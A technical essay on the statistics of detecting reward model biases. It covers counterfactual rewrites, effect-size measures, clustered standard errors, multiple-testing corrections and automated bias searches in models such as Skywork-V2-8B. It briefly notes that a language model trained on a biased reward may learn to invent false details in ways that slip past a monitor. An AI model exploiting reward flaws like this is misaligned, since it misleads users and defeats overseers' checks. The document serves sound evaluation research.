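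This kind of intervention can fail even when the features look relevant. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested it on grammatical agreement in GPT-2 by copying five features from a prompt that called for a different verb. Copying features from a standard autoencoder never changed the model's preferred verb in 512 prompts, and neither did copying five random features. Two alternative sets of features succeeded 7 and 9 per cent of the time. A null result in a reward model could therefore mean that the autoencoder missed the relevant part of the computation.

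Wang and colleagues had little success when they first searched for undesirable features that raise the reward, though they still consider the approach viable. Checking a particular edit is easier than searching for biases from scratch, but a sparse autoencoder is still better at suggesting confounds than at ruling them out, because its dictionary of features is incomplete.

### A real bias with the wrong description

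The quotation candidate shows why these checks matter even after a bias has passed every statistical test. Wang and colleagues suspected that this candidate was part of a broader bias. Before seeing the test results, they wrote a new attribute by hand that asked for specific details about the made-up event that were false but not overtly wrong. The new attribute had a bias strength of 2.52, with a margin of 0.51. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with the false details would have a 93 per cent chance of beating the original, but the judge preferred it in only 15.6 per cent of pairs.

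The quotation result was a true positive, since adding the quotations raised the reward and the judge disliked them. But the statistical test applies to the edits, and the description is only an instruction for producing them. Any other description that led to the same edits would have the same p-value. For example, when the rewriter invents a quotation, the pair fits both "quotes an official" and "invents a specific detail".

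A wrong description of the bias can lead to a bad repair. A developer who trained the reward model to penalise quotations from officials might make it mark down genuine ones, while leaving its preference for invented dates and names intact. Monitoring could also fail, because a language model trained on this reward might learn to invent details without quoting anyone, and a search for suspicious quotations would miss them.

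Triple spacing may have a similar problem. The search reached it through a chain of attributes that started with a typo in one response and went on to spelling errors, repeated words and extra spacing. In the small batches of prompts used during the search, extra spacing of any kind raised the reward by 0.91 and triple spacing by 0.41. The batches were too small for a firm comparison, but the reward model may favour irregular spacing in general rather than triple spacing in particular.

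A language model's judgment that a description fits the text doesn't show that the reward model responds to that attribute specifically. *RewardExplainer* uses a judge to score each set of mechanisms from 0 to 2 for how well its breadth matches the difference between the two responses. GPT-4o's proposals averaged about 1.4, and those of the trained explainers about 1.5 to 1.7. The judge is given the responses but not the rewards, so its scores can't show whether the reward model would respond just as strongly to something broader.

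A better approach is to test versions on which the rival descriptions disagree:

| Version of the answer | Prediction if only quotations raise the reward | Prediction if only invented details do |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an invented quotation from an official | Rises | Rises |
| Adds an invented detail in plain words | No change | Rises |
| Adds a genuine quotation that the user supplied | Rises | No change |

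The original test covers the first row, where both descriptions make the same prediction. The broader attribute nearly tests the second row, although a rewriter asked for false details may sometimes put them in quotation marks. Its large effect is good evidence that invented details raise the reward. The third row tests whether quotations have an effect of their own. If the reward rises there too, Skywork-V2-8B has two biases that the original candidate combined.

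## How large an effect has to be

A correctly described bias may still be too weak to matter. A low p-value can't rule that out, because testing four times as many pairs roughly doubles the t-statistic. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* points out that the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences does not grow with the sample in this way.

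Fein and colleagues found a weak but significant effect when they tested whether reward models favour or penalise text that resembles the writing of particular language models. Across 4,800 responses, the correlations between resemblance and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, or roughly 1 per cent of the variation in how the rewards rank the responses. With a sample that large, even a correlation of 0.03 would be significant, though it would account for less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the variation. The correlations for some individual language models were stronger, reaching 0.2 to 0.4, or 4 to 16 per cent of the variation.

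### Reward points have no common scale

Raw differences in reward can't be compared across reward models because their scores vary by such different amounts. *Reward-Weighted Sampling* (2025) reports the standard deviation of scores from six reward models on one validation set, including 0.14 for QRM, 11.18 for a Skywork model and about 1,697 for Eurus. An attribute that adds 0.35 points would therefore move a response by 2.5 standard deviations on QRM, 0.03 on the Skywork model and a negligible amount on Eurus.

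Researchers who compare reward models usually rescale the scores first. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) sets each model's lowest score in the data set to 0 and its highest to 1. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) does much the same within each reward system. This method is simple, but the scale depends on the two most extreme responses. Suppose scores run from −5 to 5, so an effect of 0.5 points is 5 per cent of the range. If the data set gains one garbled response that scores −45, the same effect falls to 1 per cent.

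The scale is less arbitrary for a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, such as Skywork-V2-8B. Each extra point multiplies the predicted odds that a response wins a comparison by about 2.7. If the model is overconfident, its scores are spread too widely and these odds are too extreme.

Other reward models need not follow the formula. In the examples that Reber and colleagues give, ArmoRM's scores range from about 0.04 to 0.17. Applied to these scores, the formula would give the highest-scoring response only a 53 per cent chance of beating the lowest-scoring one.

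### Five measures of the same effect

The eight invented pairs from the first t-test show how much the choice of measure matters. Six of the differences were positive, and raw rewards had a standard deviation of 3 across prompts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | Mean of the eight differences | 0.35 points | Depends on the reward model's scale |
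| Divided by the spread of differences | 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.89 | Measures consistency more than size |
| Divided by the spread of rewards | 0.35 / 3 | 0.12 | Depends on the mix of prompts |
| Share of pairs won | 6 out of 8 | 75% | Counts a tiny win as much as a large one |
| Bradley–Terry probability | Formula applied to 0.35 | 59% | Needs a reward model that follows the formula |

A paper could report either standardised result as "Cohen's d", a common name for a mean difference divided by a standard deviation. Cohen's rough benchmarks are 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large, so the same eight pairs show either a large effect or one below the benchmark for small. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that the benchmarks are arbitrary and that a small effect can have large consequences.

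The two results differ because the responses in a pair are nearly identical. Lakens gives the relation as

SD of differences = √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂)

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the rewards with and without the attribute, and r is the correlation between them. In the example, both standard deviations are about 3 and r is about 0.99, so the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.39. A cleaner edit raises r further and makes the first standardised effect larger, even if the average gain in reward stays the same. In the extreme case, a reward model that added exactly 0.01 points to every edited response would have an infinite effect by this measure.

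Dividing the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences gives what Lakens calls d_z. This is useful for deciding how many pairs to test, because multiplying d_z by √n gives the t statistic, but it is a poor guide to how much a bias matters.

Papers should therefore state which standard deviation they divide by. Reber and colleagues use Cohen's d in their chart comparing the naive method with double rewriting, but the caption doesn't say which standard deviation they used. The standard deviation of the differences is usually smaller than that of the scores, so using it only for the double rewrites would inflate those estimates. This might help explain why the estimated effect of sentiment is larger with double rewriting, but it could not explain why the estimated effect of length is smaller.

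### Converting points into probabilities

For a Bradley–Terry model, the formula makes a difference in points easier to interpret. The table applies it to three results that Wang and colleagues report for Skywork-V2-8B.

| Attribute | Mean difference | Implied probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words, in a search batch | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Extra spacing between words, in a search batch | 0.91 | 0.71 |
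| Specific false details about a made-up event | 2.52 | 0.93 |

The search kept the first two candidates partly because of these results, so their estimates may be too high. The third estimate has a margin of error of ±0.51, which corresponds to probabilities from 0.88 to 0.95.

These probabilities apply to a response whose reward rises by exactly the average amount. The average probability of winning is different because the formula is curved. Once a response is almost certain to win, further reward hardly changes its chances but still raises the average increase.

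In an invented example, an edit raises one response's score by 9 points and lowers each of nine others by 0.5. The mean difference is +0.45, which converts to a 61 per cent chance that the edited response is preferred. Converting each difference first and then averaging gives 44 per cent. A researcher who reported only the 61 per cent would be describing a preference that appears in just one of the ten pairs.

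The gap can be large even without such an outlier. If the differences for false details followed a bell curve around 2.52 with a standard deviation of 4, the average probability would be about 72 per cent rather than 93. To estimate how often the reward model would choose the edited response, a researcher should convert each difference to a probability and then average the probabilities. The mean difference is still worth reporting because it is the definition of bias strength.

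### A yardstick from answers to the same prompt

The spread of rewards across different prompts is a poor divisor, because the Bradley–Terry penalty doesn't fix the general level of the scores from one prompt to the next. A better yardstick is probably the natural spread among responses to a single prompt:

relative effect = bias strength / √(average variance of the rewards among responses to the same prompt)

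One argument, though not an established standard, is that a bias matters to the extent that it can change the order of responses to the same prompt, because training and best-of-N selection both compare such responses. An attribute that adds 0.35 points can often decide which response wins if rewards for the same prompt typically vary by 0.2 points, but rarely if they vary by 10.

Existing methods use this spread for other purposes. *DARC* (2026) combines several reward models and standardises their scores within each prompt, because the models differ in scale and offset. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, takes the reward for each attempt in a group, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes this for robots. With language models, the group is normally a set of answers to one prompt. Multiplying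 every score by 100 changes neither GRPO's result nor the relative effect.

To continue the invented example, suppose a researcher samples 16 responses to each prompt and finds that the rewards for a single prompt typically have a standard deviation of 1.4. The relative effect is then 0.35 / 1.4 = 0.25. If the rewards are normally distributed, the attribute would raise a response from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

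When an effect is divided by the spread among responses, its apparent size depends on where those responses come from. Wang and colleagues sampled from six models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, whose answers probably vary more in quality than repeated answers from one model. Dividing by that wider spread would make a bias look smaller than it would during the training of a single model. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, the spread is so small that even a trivial effect will look large. The responses should therefore come from the model that the developer intends to train, at the settings used in training.

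A yardstick also lets researchers choose, before running the test, the smallest effect worth acting on. Fein and colleagues did something similar when checking whether their repairs had harmed the reward models. They tested whether accuracy had fallen by less than 5 percentage points, a margin that matched the spread among the top-ranked models on the benchmark.

For a suspected bias, the researcher subtracts the margin before calculating t:

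t = (mean difference − margin) / standard error

Suppose the margin is 0.2 points, which corresponds to a 55 per cent chance of winning. The eight pairs have a mean of 0.35 and a standard error of 0.14, so testing against 0.2 instead of zero lowers t from 2.5 to about 1.1 and raises the p-value from 0.02 to about 0.16. The pairs are good evidence that the attribute raises the reward, but weak evidence that it does so by more than 0.2 points. With the same mean and scatter, about 21 pairs would be enough to show an effect above the margin, before any correction for testing many candidates.

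### Comparing the share of wins with people's choices

Counts of wins don't depend on a reward model's scale, so they can be compared across models. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer on 24 to 63 per cent of the questions, depending on the model.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used two such shares as the main measures in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. The *skew rate* is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the response with the exaggerated feature. The *miscalibration rate* is the share in which its preference differs from the human majority's. Overall, models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60 per cent of cases.

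A skew rate is sometimes better compared with the rate for people than with 50 per cent. The reward models preferred the response with more jargon in 47.5 per cent of pairs, close to what indifference would produce, while people preferred it in only 20.9 per cent. The reward models preferred the longer response in 60.1 per cent of pairs, and people did in 33.7 per cent. Both gaps are roughly 26 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points at about 100 pairs per feature, so they are probably real, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

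Similar overall rates can also hide disagreement on individual pairs. The reward models preferred flattering responses about as often as people did, yet they disagreed with the majority on about 41 per cent of pairs. The language models used as judges had a clearer bias, choosing the flattering response in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

Some of the disagreement on individual pairs is probably noise in the human verdicts. Three people judged each pair, and Bharadwaj and colleagues scored their agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and two thirds for a two-to-one split. If all three chose between the responses by coin flip, agreement would average 75 per cent. Excluding ties and three-way splits, the actual averages were 71.9 per cent for length and 74.1 per cent for sycophancy. Judges could also declare a tie, which lowers the agreement expected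 by chance, but the majority verdict on any one of these pairs is still weak evidence of what people want. Agreement was higher for vagueness, at 85.7 per cent, but the three judges there were the paper's own authors.

The size of the effect also depends on how heavily the edit applies the feature. In one example for length, the edit expands a ten-word sentence about exercise to 41 words and adds phrases such as "muscular fortification". The skew rate for length therefore describes a preference for much longer text, and adding a few words might have a much smaller effect.

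### The same attribute on different prompts

Wang and colleagues measured how Skywork-V2-8B responds to seven formatting features, including bold text, lists and emojis. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of data sets, the model favoured only bold text. On 64 prompts asking how to do everyday tasks, it also strongly favoured lists. The rewriters had to preserve all other formatting, so the difference between the two sets probably reflects the prompts rather than careless editing.

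As with triple spacing, an average across all prompts can hide a large effect on one type of prompt. If a list added 2 points to how-to answers and nothing elsewhere, and how-to questions made up 5 per cent of the prompts, the average effect would be 0.1 points. A developer of a cooking assistant would care about the 2 points. Researchers should therefore report the effect for each type of prompt and weight any overall average by how often users send each type.

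The effect can also reverse between reward models. Fein and colleagues found that an older model based on DeBERTa favours verbose solutions to mathematics problems, while several newer models penalise them. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected for it.

### Several rewrites of one response

A researcher with 64 prompts and three rewriters has 192 differences, but not 192 independent observations. If the reward model gives higher scores to lists in answers to one particular prompt, all three rewrites for that prompt will probably score higher. An ordinary standard error treats the three results as independent, so it comes out too small.

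If each of the eight invented differences appears three times, the mean stays at 0.35, but t rises from 2.5 to 4.6 and the p-value falls from 0.02 to below 0.0001, even though the copies contain no new information.

The remedy is to group the errors by prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two language models on related questions, and it works equally well for two versions of a response:

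standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over prompts of (total deviation within the prompt)²)

Here n is the number of differences, and a deviation is one difference minus the overall mean. The formula adds up each prompt's deviations before squaring, so rewrites that deviate in the same direction increase the standard error. For the copied data, it gives 0.13 instead of the misleading 0.08. This is slightly below the 0.14 from the original eight pairs because the formula doesn't adjust for the low number of prompts. When every prompt has the same number of rewrites, it is simpler to average the differences within each prompt and run the usual t-test on the averages, which gives the same 0.14 as the original pairs.

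In real evaluations of language models, Miller found that grouping made the standard error 1.1 times as large on one reading test, three times as large on another, and 1.9 times as large on a test that asks each mathematics question in several languages. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides functions for this kind of analysis.

If each prompt has m rewrites and their differences have a correlation of ρ, the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Wang and colleagues report a considerable correlation between each pair of rewriters. If it were 0.5, the factor for three rewriters would be 1.4. They pooled all three to calculate the confidence intervals for the formatting results, so at that correlation the intervals would be about 30 per cent too narrow if the calculation ignored the grouping. The preference for lists is strong enough that wider intervals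 would probably not change the conclusion. In their final tests of the 17 candidates, they avoid the problem by analysing each rewriter separately.

The correlation also affects how best to spend a limited budget. If it is 0.5, three rewrites of each of 64 responses give about as much precision as 96 independent pairs, while one rewrite for each of 192 prompts gives the precision of 192. Adding more rewriters per response can't help much, because at a correlation of 0.5 even an unlimited number would only halve the variance. A researcher who wants both precision and a check on rewriters' quirks could use more prompts and randomly assign a rewriter to each.

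Prompts can be related too. Wang and colleagues had one language model invent scenarios and another write several prompts for each. Two prompts about the same scenario may well produce similar differences, so it is safer to group the errors by scenario than by prompt.

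## Limiting false discoveries among hundreds of candidates

Testing hundreds of candidates produces false confirmations even when the standard error for each one is correct. Suppose a researcher tests 300 candidates, of which 30 raise the reward. Each test uses the 5 per cent significance level and has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which is called its *power*. On average, 24 of the 30 real candidates pass, along with 13.5 of the other 270, so about 36 per cent of the confirmations are false.

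In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2014), Colquhoun calculates the same 36 per cent false discovery rate for drug trials in which a tenth of the drugs work. The rate depends on the proportion of real effects, so it would be the same for 3 real candidates among 30. It falls to about 6 per cent if half the candidates are real and rises to 86 per cent if only 1 per cent are. In *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’* (2015), Loiselle and Ramchandra reply that if scientists' hypotheses are right 55 per cent of the time, only 5 per cent of their discoveries are false.

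Nobody knows what proportion of the candidate biases that a language model proposes are real. Wang and colleagues tried about 320 attributes on each of 20 topics, or roughly 6,400 candidates, and narrowed them to 17. Real biases are probably rare among the candidates at the start of such a search and common by the end.

The number of tests matters more for the chance of at least one false confirmation. If the tests are independent, testing 14 worthless candidates gives a 51 per cent chance of one, and testing 270 makes one practically certain.

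### Three corrections on ten p-values

One approach is to limit the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false confirmation among all the candidates tested. The Bonferroni correction does this by confirming only candidates with p ≤ α/m, where α is the significance level and m is the number of tests. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so m tests at α/m have a family-wise error rate of at most α.

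Holm's method gives the same guarantee and sometimes confirms more candidates. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The other school limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of confirmed candidates that are false, counting the share as zero when nothing passes. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed this as an alternative to family-wise control. Their method also sorts the p-values, then finds the largest rank i for which

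p at rank i ≤ (i / m) × q

where q is the false share the researcher will tolerate. It confirms the candidate at that rank and every candidate with a smaller p-value.

The table shows the results of applying all three methods to ten p-values, with α and q both set to 0.05. The three largest p-values, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, are not significant under any of the methods.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
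|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| Confirmed | 6 without correction | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Holm's method would have confirmed a third candidate if its p-value had been 0.006. With 300 candidates the difference is tiny, because Holm's limit rises only from 0.00017 to 0.00018 after 24 confirmations.

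The Benjamini–Hochberg limits come from a rough estimate of the false share. If none of the ten candidates were real, we would expect about 10 × 0.021 = 0.21 of them to have a p-value of 0.021 or less. Five do, so the estimated false share is 0.21 / 5, or 4.2 per cent. Including the sixth would raise the estimate to 0.34 / 6, or 5.7 per cent, which is above the allowed share.

All of these corrections depend on counting every test. In *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, Colquhoun points out that they leave the p-value unchanged when there is only one experiment. A team that tests 300 candidates but treats each as a separate study therefore gets no protection from them.

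### What the list is for

Benjamini and Hochberg note that the two error rates are equal when no real effects exist, so in that case either approach limits the chance of a false confirmation to 5 per cent. The approaches differ when many candidates are real. Suppose the researcher with 300 candidates collects enough data for 80 per cent power after correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg list then has about 25 candidates, of which about one is false. If the tests are independent, the chance that the list contains at least one false candidate is roughly two in three. Bonferroni keeps that chance below 5 per cent.

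Colquhoun thinks Bonferroni is arguably too harsh and generally prefers Benjamini–Hochberg. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Bonferroni may be too conservative, but they choose it because they care more about eliminating false positives. The choice depends on how harmful a false positive would be compared with a missed bias.

Family-wise control suits results that must each hold up individually, such as one that supports a published claim that a particular reward model favours invented quotations, or a decision to retrain the model against that attribute. If the bias doesn't exist, the retraining wastes effort and may introduce a new fault. False discovery rate control suits a list that people will use as a whole, such as 25 candidates whose sample pairs someone will read. A false candidate on that list wastes a little reading time, while a strict correction might have removed several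 real biases.

A false discovery rate of 5 per cent applies to the whole list. If a journalist picks the three strangest candidates, the share of false discoveries among those three could be much higher.

### Near-duplicate candidates

Automated searches tend to produce groups of similar candidates because they create new candidates by modifying ones that scored well. In Wang and colleagues' search, for example, triple spacing was a variation on extra spacing, and every response with triple spaces also has extra spaces.

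The Bonferroni and Holm corrections remain valid however the tests are related, but near-duplicate candidates make them stricter than necessary. If 300 candidates are 100 ideas in three wordings each, dividing α by 300 instead of 100 needlessly reduces statistical power.

Benjamini–Hochberg relies on an assumption about how the tests are related. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that it still controls the false discovery rate under a condition called positive regression dependency. Roughly, a high test result for a candidate with no real effect must not make high results for the others less likely. Near-duplicates tested on the same prompts will probably meet this condition, since their results rise and fall together, but opposites such as "adds a list" and "removes a list" may not.

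False discoveries can cluster even when their average share is controlled. If ten candidates are wordings of the same false idea, they will often all pass or all fail, so most lists of discoveries will include none of them and an occasional list will include all ten.

Merging duplicates only after the test can also let a weaker candidate pass because of another candidate's duplicates. Suppose the search behind the ten p-values had also produced ten rewordings of its strongest candidate, each with a p-value of 0.0001. There are now 20 tests, and the candidate at 0.034 moves from rank 6 to rank 16. Its limit rises to (16 / 20) × 0.05 = 0.04, so it passes, although the evidence for it hasn't changed. Merging the 11 versions of the strongest candidate then leaves six distinct confirmed biases, one more than without the rewordings.

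*Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, 2018) shows how this kind of filtering can break the false discovery rate guarantee. In the paper's illustration, removing redundant findings doubles the share of findings that are false, from one sixth to one third. Filtering preserves family-wise control, because removing candidates from a list with no false confirmations cannot create one. Wang and colleagues can therefore remove duplicates by hand after a Bonferroni test without weakening its guarantee.

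Katsevich and colleagues also propose a remedy, Focused BH, which estimates the false share from the number of findings that remain after merging:

estimated false share = m × t / (number of distinct candidates with p ≤ t)

Here t is the p-value cut-off, and the method uses the largest t that keeps the estimate at or below q. In the example with 20 tests, a cut-off of 0.004 gives an estimate of 20 × 0.004 / 2, or 4 per cent. A cut-off of 0.008 gives 5.3 per cent, and higher cut-offs give larger estimates still, so Focused BH confirms only two distinct biases. Its proof covers positively dependent tests if adding or strengthening findings never reduces the number left after filtering. Merging findings by a fixed grouping meets that condition.

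It is usually better to merge duplicates before testing, based on their descriptions rather than their p-values. In the example, this restores the original ten tests and all five confirmations. Wang and colleagues use a language model to group similar candidates in every round of the search, which removes many duplicates before validation.

### The price in counterfactual pairs

A stricter threshold requires more data. For a paired test, the number of pairs is approximately

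n = ((z₁ + z₂) / d)²

where d is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, z₁ is the cut-off for significance in standard errors, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80 per cent power. A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level has a z₁ of 1.96, so detecting an effect of 0.2 takes ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.2)² = 196 pairs. With Bonferroni for 300 candidates, z₁ rises to about 3.76 and the requirement to about 530 pairs.

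| Candidates tested | Significance level for each | Pairs needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 196 |
| 30 | 0.0017 | 397 |
| 300 | 0.00017 | 530 |
| 3,000 | 0.000017 | 662 |

Testing ten times as many candidates adds only about 130 pairs to each test after the initial jump. One-sided tests, which suit a search for attributes that raise the reward, need about 155 pairs for a single candidate and about 490 pairs per candidate when there are 300.

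The same formula roughly estimates the data needed for the judge. If the judge never declares a tie, a win rate of 40 per cent is about 0.2 standard deviations below one half.

A researcher who applies the correction without collecting more data will miss most weak biases. With 196 pairs per candidate, Bonferroni for 300 candidates cuts the power of the two-sided test from 80 to about 17 per cent. Only about five of the 30 real biases would pass, and their estimated effects would average about 0.31 instead of the true 0.2, because an effect that small passes mainly when chance inflates the estimate. Colquhoun found a smaller exaggeration in simulated experiments with 78 per cent power, where the significant results overstated the true effect by 14 per cent.

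Benjamini–Hochberg needs fewer pairs here. With 30 real biases among 300 candidates, about 340 pairs per candidate would give it 80 per cent power. The reduction depends on the number of real biases, because each one that passes raises the p-value cutoff for the rest.

Testing in two stages also saves data. Testing all 300 candidates on 530 pairs each takes 159,000 pairs. The researcher could first test each candidate on 258 pairs at the uncorrected 5 per cent level, then retest the roughly 40 survivors on new prompts, using about 500 pairs each and a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests. This takes about 97,000 pairs and still finds 80 per cent of the real biases. The first stage can use a looser threshold because the guarantee against false discoveries comes entirely from the second.

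### The two-of-three-rewriters test

Wang and colleagues also use two stages, but they correct for multiple comparisons at both. They aim to end the search with ten candidates per topic, then validate these on new prompts with edits from all three rewriters. They multiply each candidate's p-values for the reward and the judge by the number of candidates entering validation, and both results must be below 0.05. With ten candidates, each original p-value must therefore be below 0.005.

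This limits the expected number of false confirmations to 0.05 per topic, or one across the 20 topics. The actual number may be higher because validation pools the results from the three rewriters. If the test ignores a correlation of 0.5 between those results, a reported p-value of 0.005 should be about 0.03. That error would undo most of the correction for ten candidates.

The final test, which treats each rewriter separately, is a *partial conjunction test*. It asks whether at least two of the three show the effect. Wang and colleagues sort the three p-values and double the middle one:

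p = 2 × middle p-value

If the p-values are 0.0001, 0.02 and 0.4, the result is 0.04.

The doubling accounts for the worst case, in which one rewriter's edits have a real, strong effect and the other two rewriters' edits have none. The strong effect gives the smallest p-value, so the middle one is the smaller of the other two, which reflect only chance. The probability that at least one of those two falls below a threshold t is at most 2t. Without the doubling, requiring two p-values below 0.05 could therefore give a false result almost 10 per cent of the time. The bound holds even when the rewriters' results are correlated, as they are here.

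The appendix gives two conflicting descriptions of the next correction. According to the text, Wang and colleagues apply Bonferroni separately to each topic, which would mean multiplying each p-value by two or three, but according to the caption of the results table, they multiply every p-value by 17, the total number of finalists.

The published numbers match the caption. For example, one Python candidate adds a "Notes:" subsection to the documentation inside each function. Its middle result for the reward is +0.56 with a margin of 0.38, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. Doubling that to 0.004 and multiplying by 17 gives about 0.07, close to the published 0.074. Multiplying by 2 instead, for the two candidates in that topic, would give less than 0.01. Three other candidates whose p-values can be checked the same way also match a factor of 17.

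The choice does not change the list of ten confirmed biases, but two candidates come close to qualifying under the correction by topic. The "Notes:" candidate would pass the reward test but narrowly fail the judge test, with a p-value of 0.011 against a threshold of 0.01. The TikTok candidate with the very large effect for GPT-5-mini would pass the judge test but narrowly fail the reward test, with a p-value of 0.0104.

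The final test is strict because, with a threshold of 0.01, 17 candidates and the doubling, the middle p-value has to be below 0.0003. Judging by the published intervals, each candidate was tested on about 250 prompts. Triple spacing passes easily because its standardised effect on questions about politics is about 0.5 with GPT-5-mini's edits. With 250 prompts, an attribute with a standardised effect of 0.2 for every rewriter would pass the reward test only about a third of the time, so the seven finalists that failed may include some real but weaker biases.

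### Why two required tests need no extra correction

The correction should count 17 tests rather than 34, even though each candidate has one test for the reward and another for the judge, because a candidate must pass both to be confirmed. A confirmation is false if at least one of the two effects is absent, which requires the candidate to pass the test for an absent effect by chance. At the 1 per cent level, this happens at most 1 per cent of the time, however easily the candidate passes the other test.

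For example, "Hope this helps!" will pass the reward test almost every time, so the judge test alone has to keep it off the list, and the 1 per cent limit on that test is enough. The researcher would need an extra correction only if passing either test were sufficient, because a worthless candidate would then have two chances to get on the list.

Requiring a bias to pass both tests lowers power. If each test has 80 per cent power and the two are independent, a real bias will pass both 64 per cent of the time.

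A researcher can use the same reasoning to require that the same two rewriters show both effects. For each rewriter, the researcher takes the larger of the reward and judge p-values, which is small only if that rewriter shows both effects. The researcher then doubles the middle of these three values to test whether at least two rewriters show both. The published intervals suggest that only the two confirmed biases that depend on a single rewriter would fail this test.

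### Accepting any increase

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, use a far more lenient rule in an automated search for biases in language models that act as judges. Their test set, JudgeBench, has 620 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one subtly wrong answer. For each candidate bias, a larger language model rewrites the wrong answers to display the suspected feature while trying to keep them wrong. The candidate passes if

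error rate on the edited pairs > error rate on the original pairs

The rule requires no minimum increase, and it includes no significance test or correction for the number of candidates. A candidate with no effect would pass about half the time. In the example with 270 worthless candidates and 30 real ones, about 135 of the worthless ones would pass, so more than 80 per cent of the confirmations would be false.

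The detailed results for one judge, Qwen3-8B, are better than that. Of its 14 accepted biases, 12 raised the error rate by about 4 to 10 percentage points. If an edit changes 15 per cent of the verdicts, in either direction, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points. Most of the 12 would then survive a Bonferroni correction for 14 tests, although increases of about 4 points would be borderline. A proper correction would also have to include the candidates that failed.

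The other two look like noise. "Moral licensing", in which good behaviour seems to excuse bad behaviour, raised the error rate from 36.7 to 37.1 per cent, a difference of two or three answers. The error rate on the unedited pairs varied between 36.6 and 37.1 per cent from one round to the next. "Stereotype bias" raised the error rate by less than one percentage point.

Small increases could also come from the editing. Lai and colleagues used another language model to check whether the supposedly wrong answer in each pair matched the correct one. It did in 6.6 per cent of the original pairs and 8.5 per cent of the edited ones. This rise of 1.9 percentage points is much smaller than the average increase in errors, as they note, but larger than the increase for either of the two weakest biases. A correction for multiple testing would not remove this problem, because such corrections deal only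 with chance.

A lenient rule is easier to defend when the accepted biases are used to make training data, because a few false discoveries probably do little harm there. Lai and colleagues used the accepted biases to make the rejected answers in a preference data set more appealing, then trained two judges on the edited data. Overall error on a separate benchmark fell from 14.3 to 13.3 per cent for a Mistral model and from 21.5 to 20.3 per cent for a Llama model, while training on the unedited data raised it for both.

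False discoveries matter more when researchers compare the number of biases in different models. Lai and colleagues accepted 48 biases for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 27 for the 7-billion and 19 for the 14-billion, and concluded that stronger models are less affected by bias. But their search derives candidates from a judge's mistakes, so a weaker judge may produce more candidates. If about half of the candidates that aren't real biases pass, the weaker judge would have a longer list even if both judges had the same number of real biases.

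## Keeping the search for candidates apart from the test

Corrections for multiple testing require a count of every candidate tested. An automated search makes counting awkward, because it tries hundreds of attributes, drops most of them and builds new ones from those that scored well. The usual solution is to test the remaining candidates on held-out prompts, which the search did not use. The correction then has to count only the candidates tested on those prompts.

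### How a search produces candidates

Wang and colleagues start their search by collecting responses from six language models to prompts on one topic and scoring them with the reward model. They then reverse the scores, so that the responses with the highest rewards look like the worst ones, and show another language model several responses to the same prompt with the reversed scores. They ask it to propose features that are more common in the low-scoring responses, which encourages it to describe faults. They don't mention that they are looking for reward model biases, because the model might then repeat known biases from its training data.

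After merging similar proposals, they start with 64 candidates and run five rounds:

1. From the second round on, a language model writes four variations of each surviving candidate.
2. GPT-5-mini edits responses to add each attribute, using 16 prompts in the first round and 32 in each later one.
3. The search drops up to 40 per cent of the candidates for low bias strength, but none that raised the reward. It then drops up to 30 per cent for a high judge win rate, but none with a rate below one half.
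4. It keeps the 16 candidates with the best combinations of high bias strength and low judge win rate, or ten in the last round.

The search covers 320 candidates, made up of 64 original ones and 64 variations in each of four later rounds. Candidates that survive a round are compared again in the next on a new batch of prompts, so one that survived only by luck will often drop out. At most ten candidates go on to validation.

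Wang and colleagues also tried 320 candidates in three rounds and in a single round. Five rounds gave the best results and one round the worst, although they ran each version only once, and only six of the 20 topics produced any validated candidates. Better proposals may not fully explain the difference, because in the single-round version a candidate could reach the last ten by doing well on one batch of 32 prompts, without having to repeat its success.

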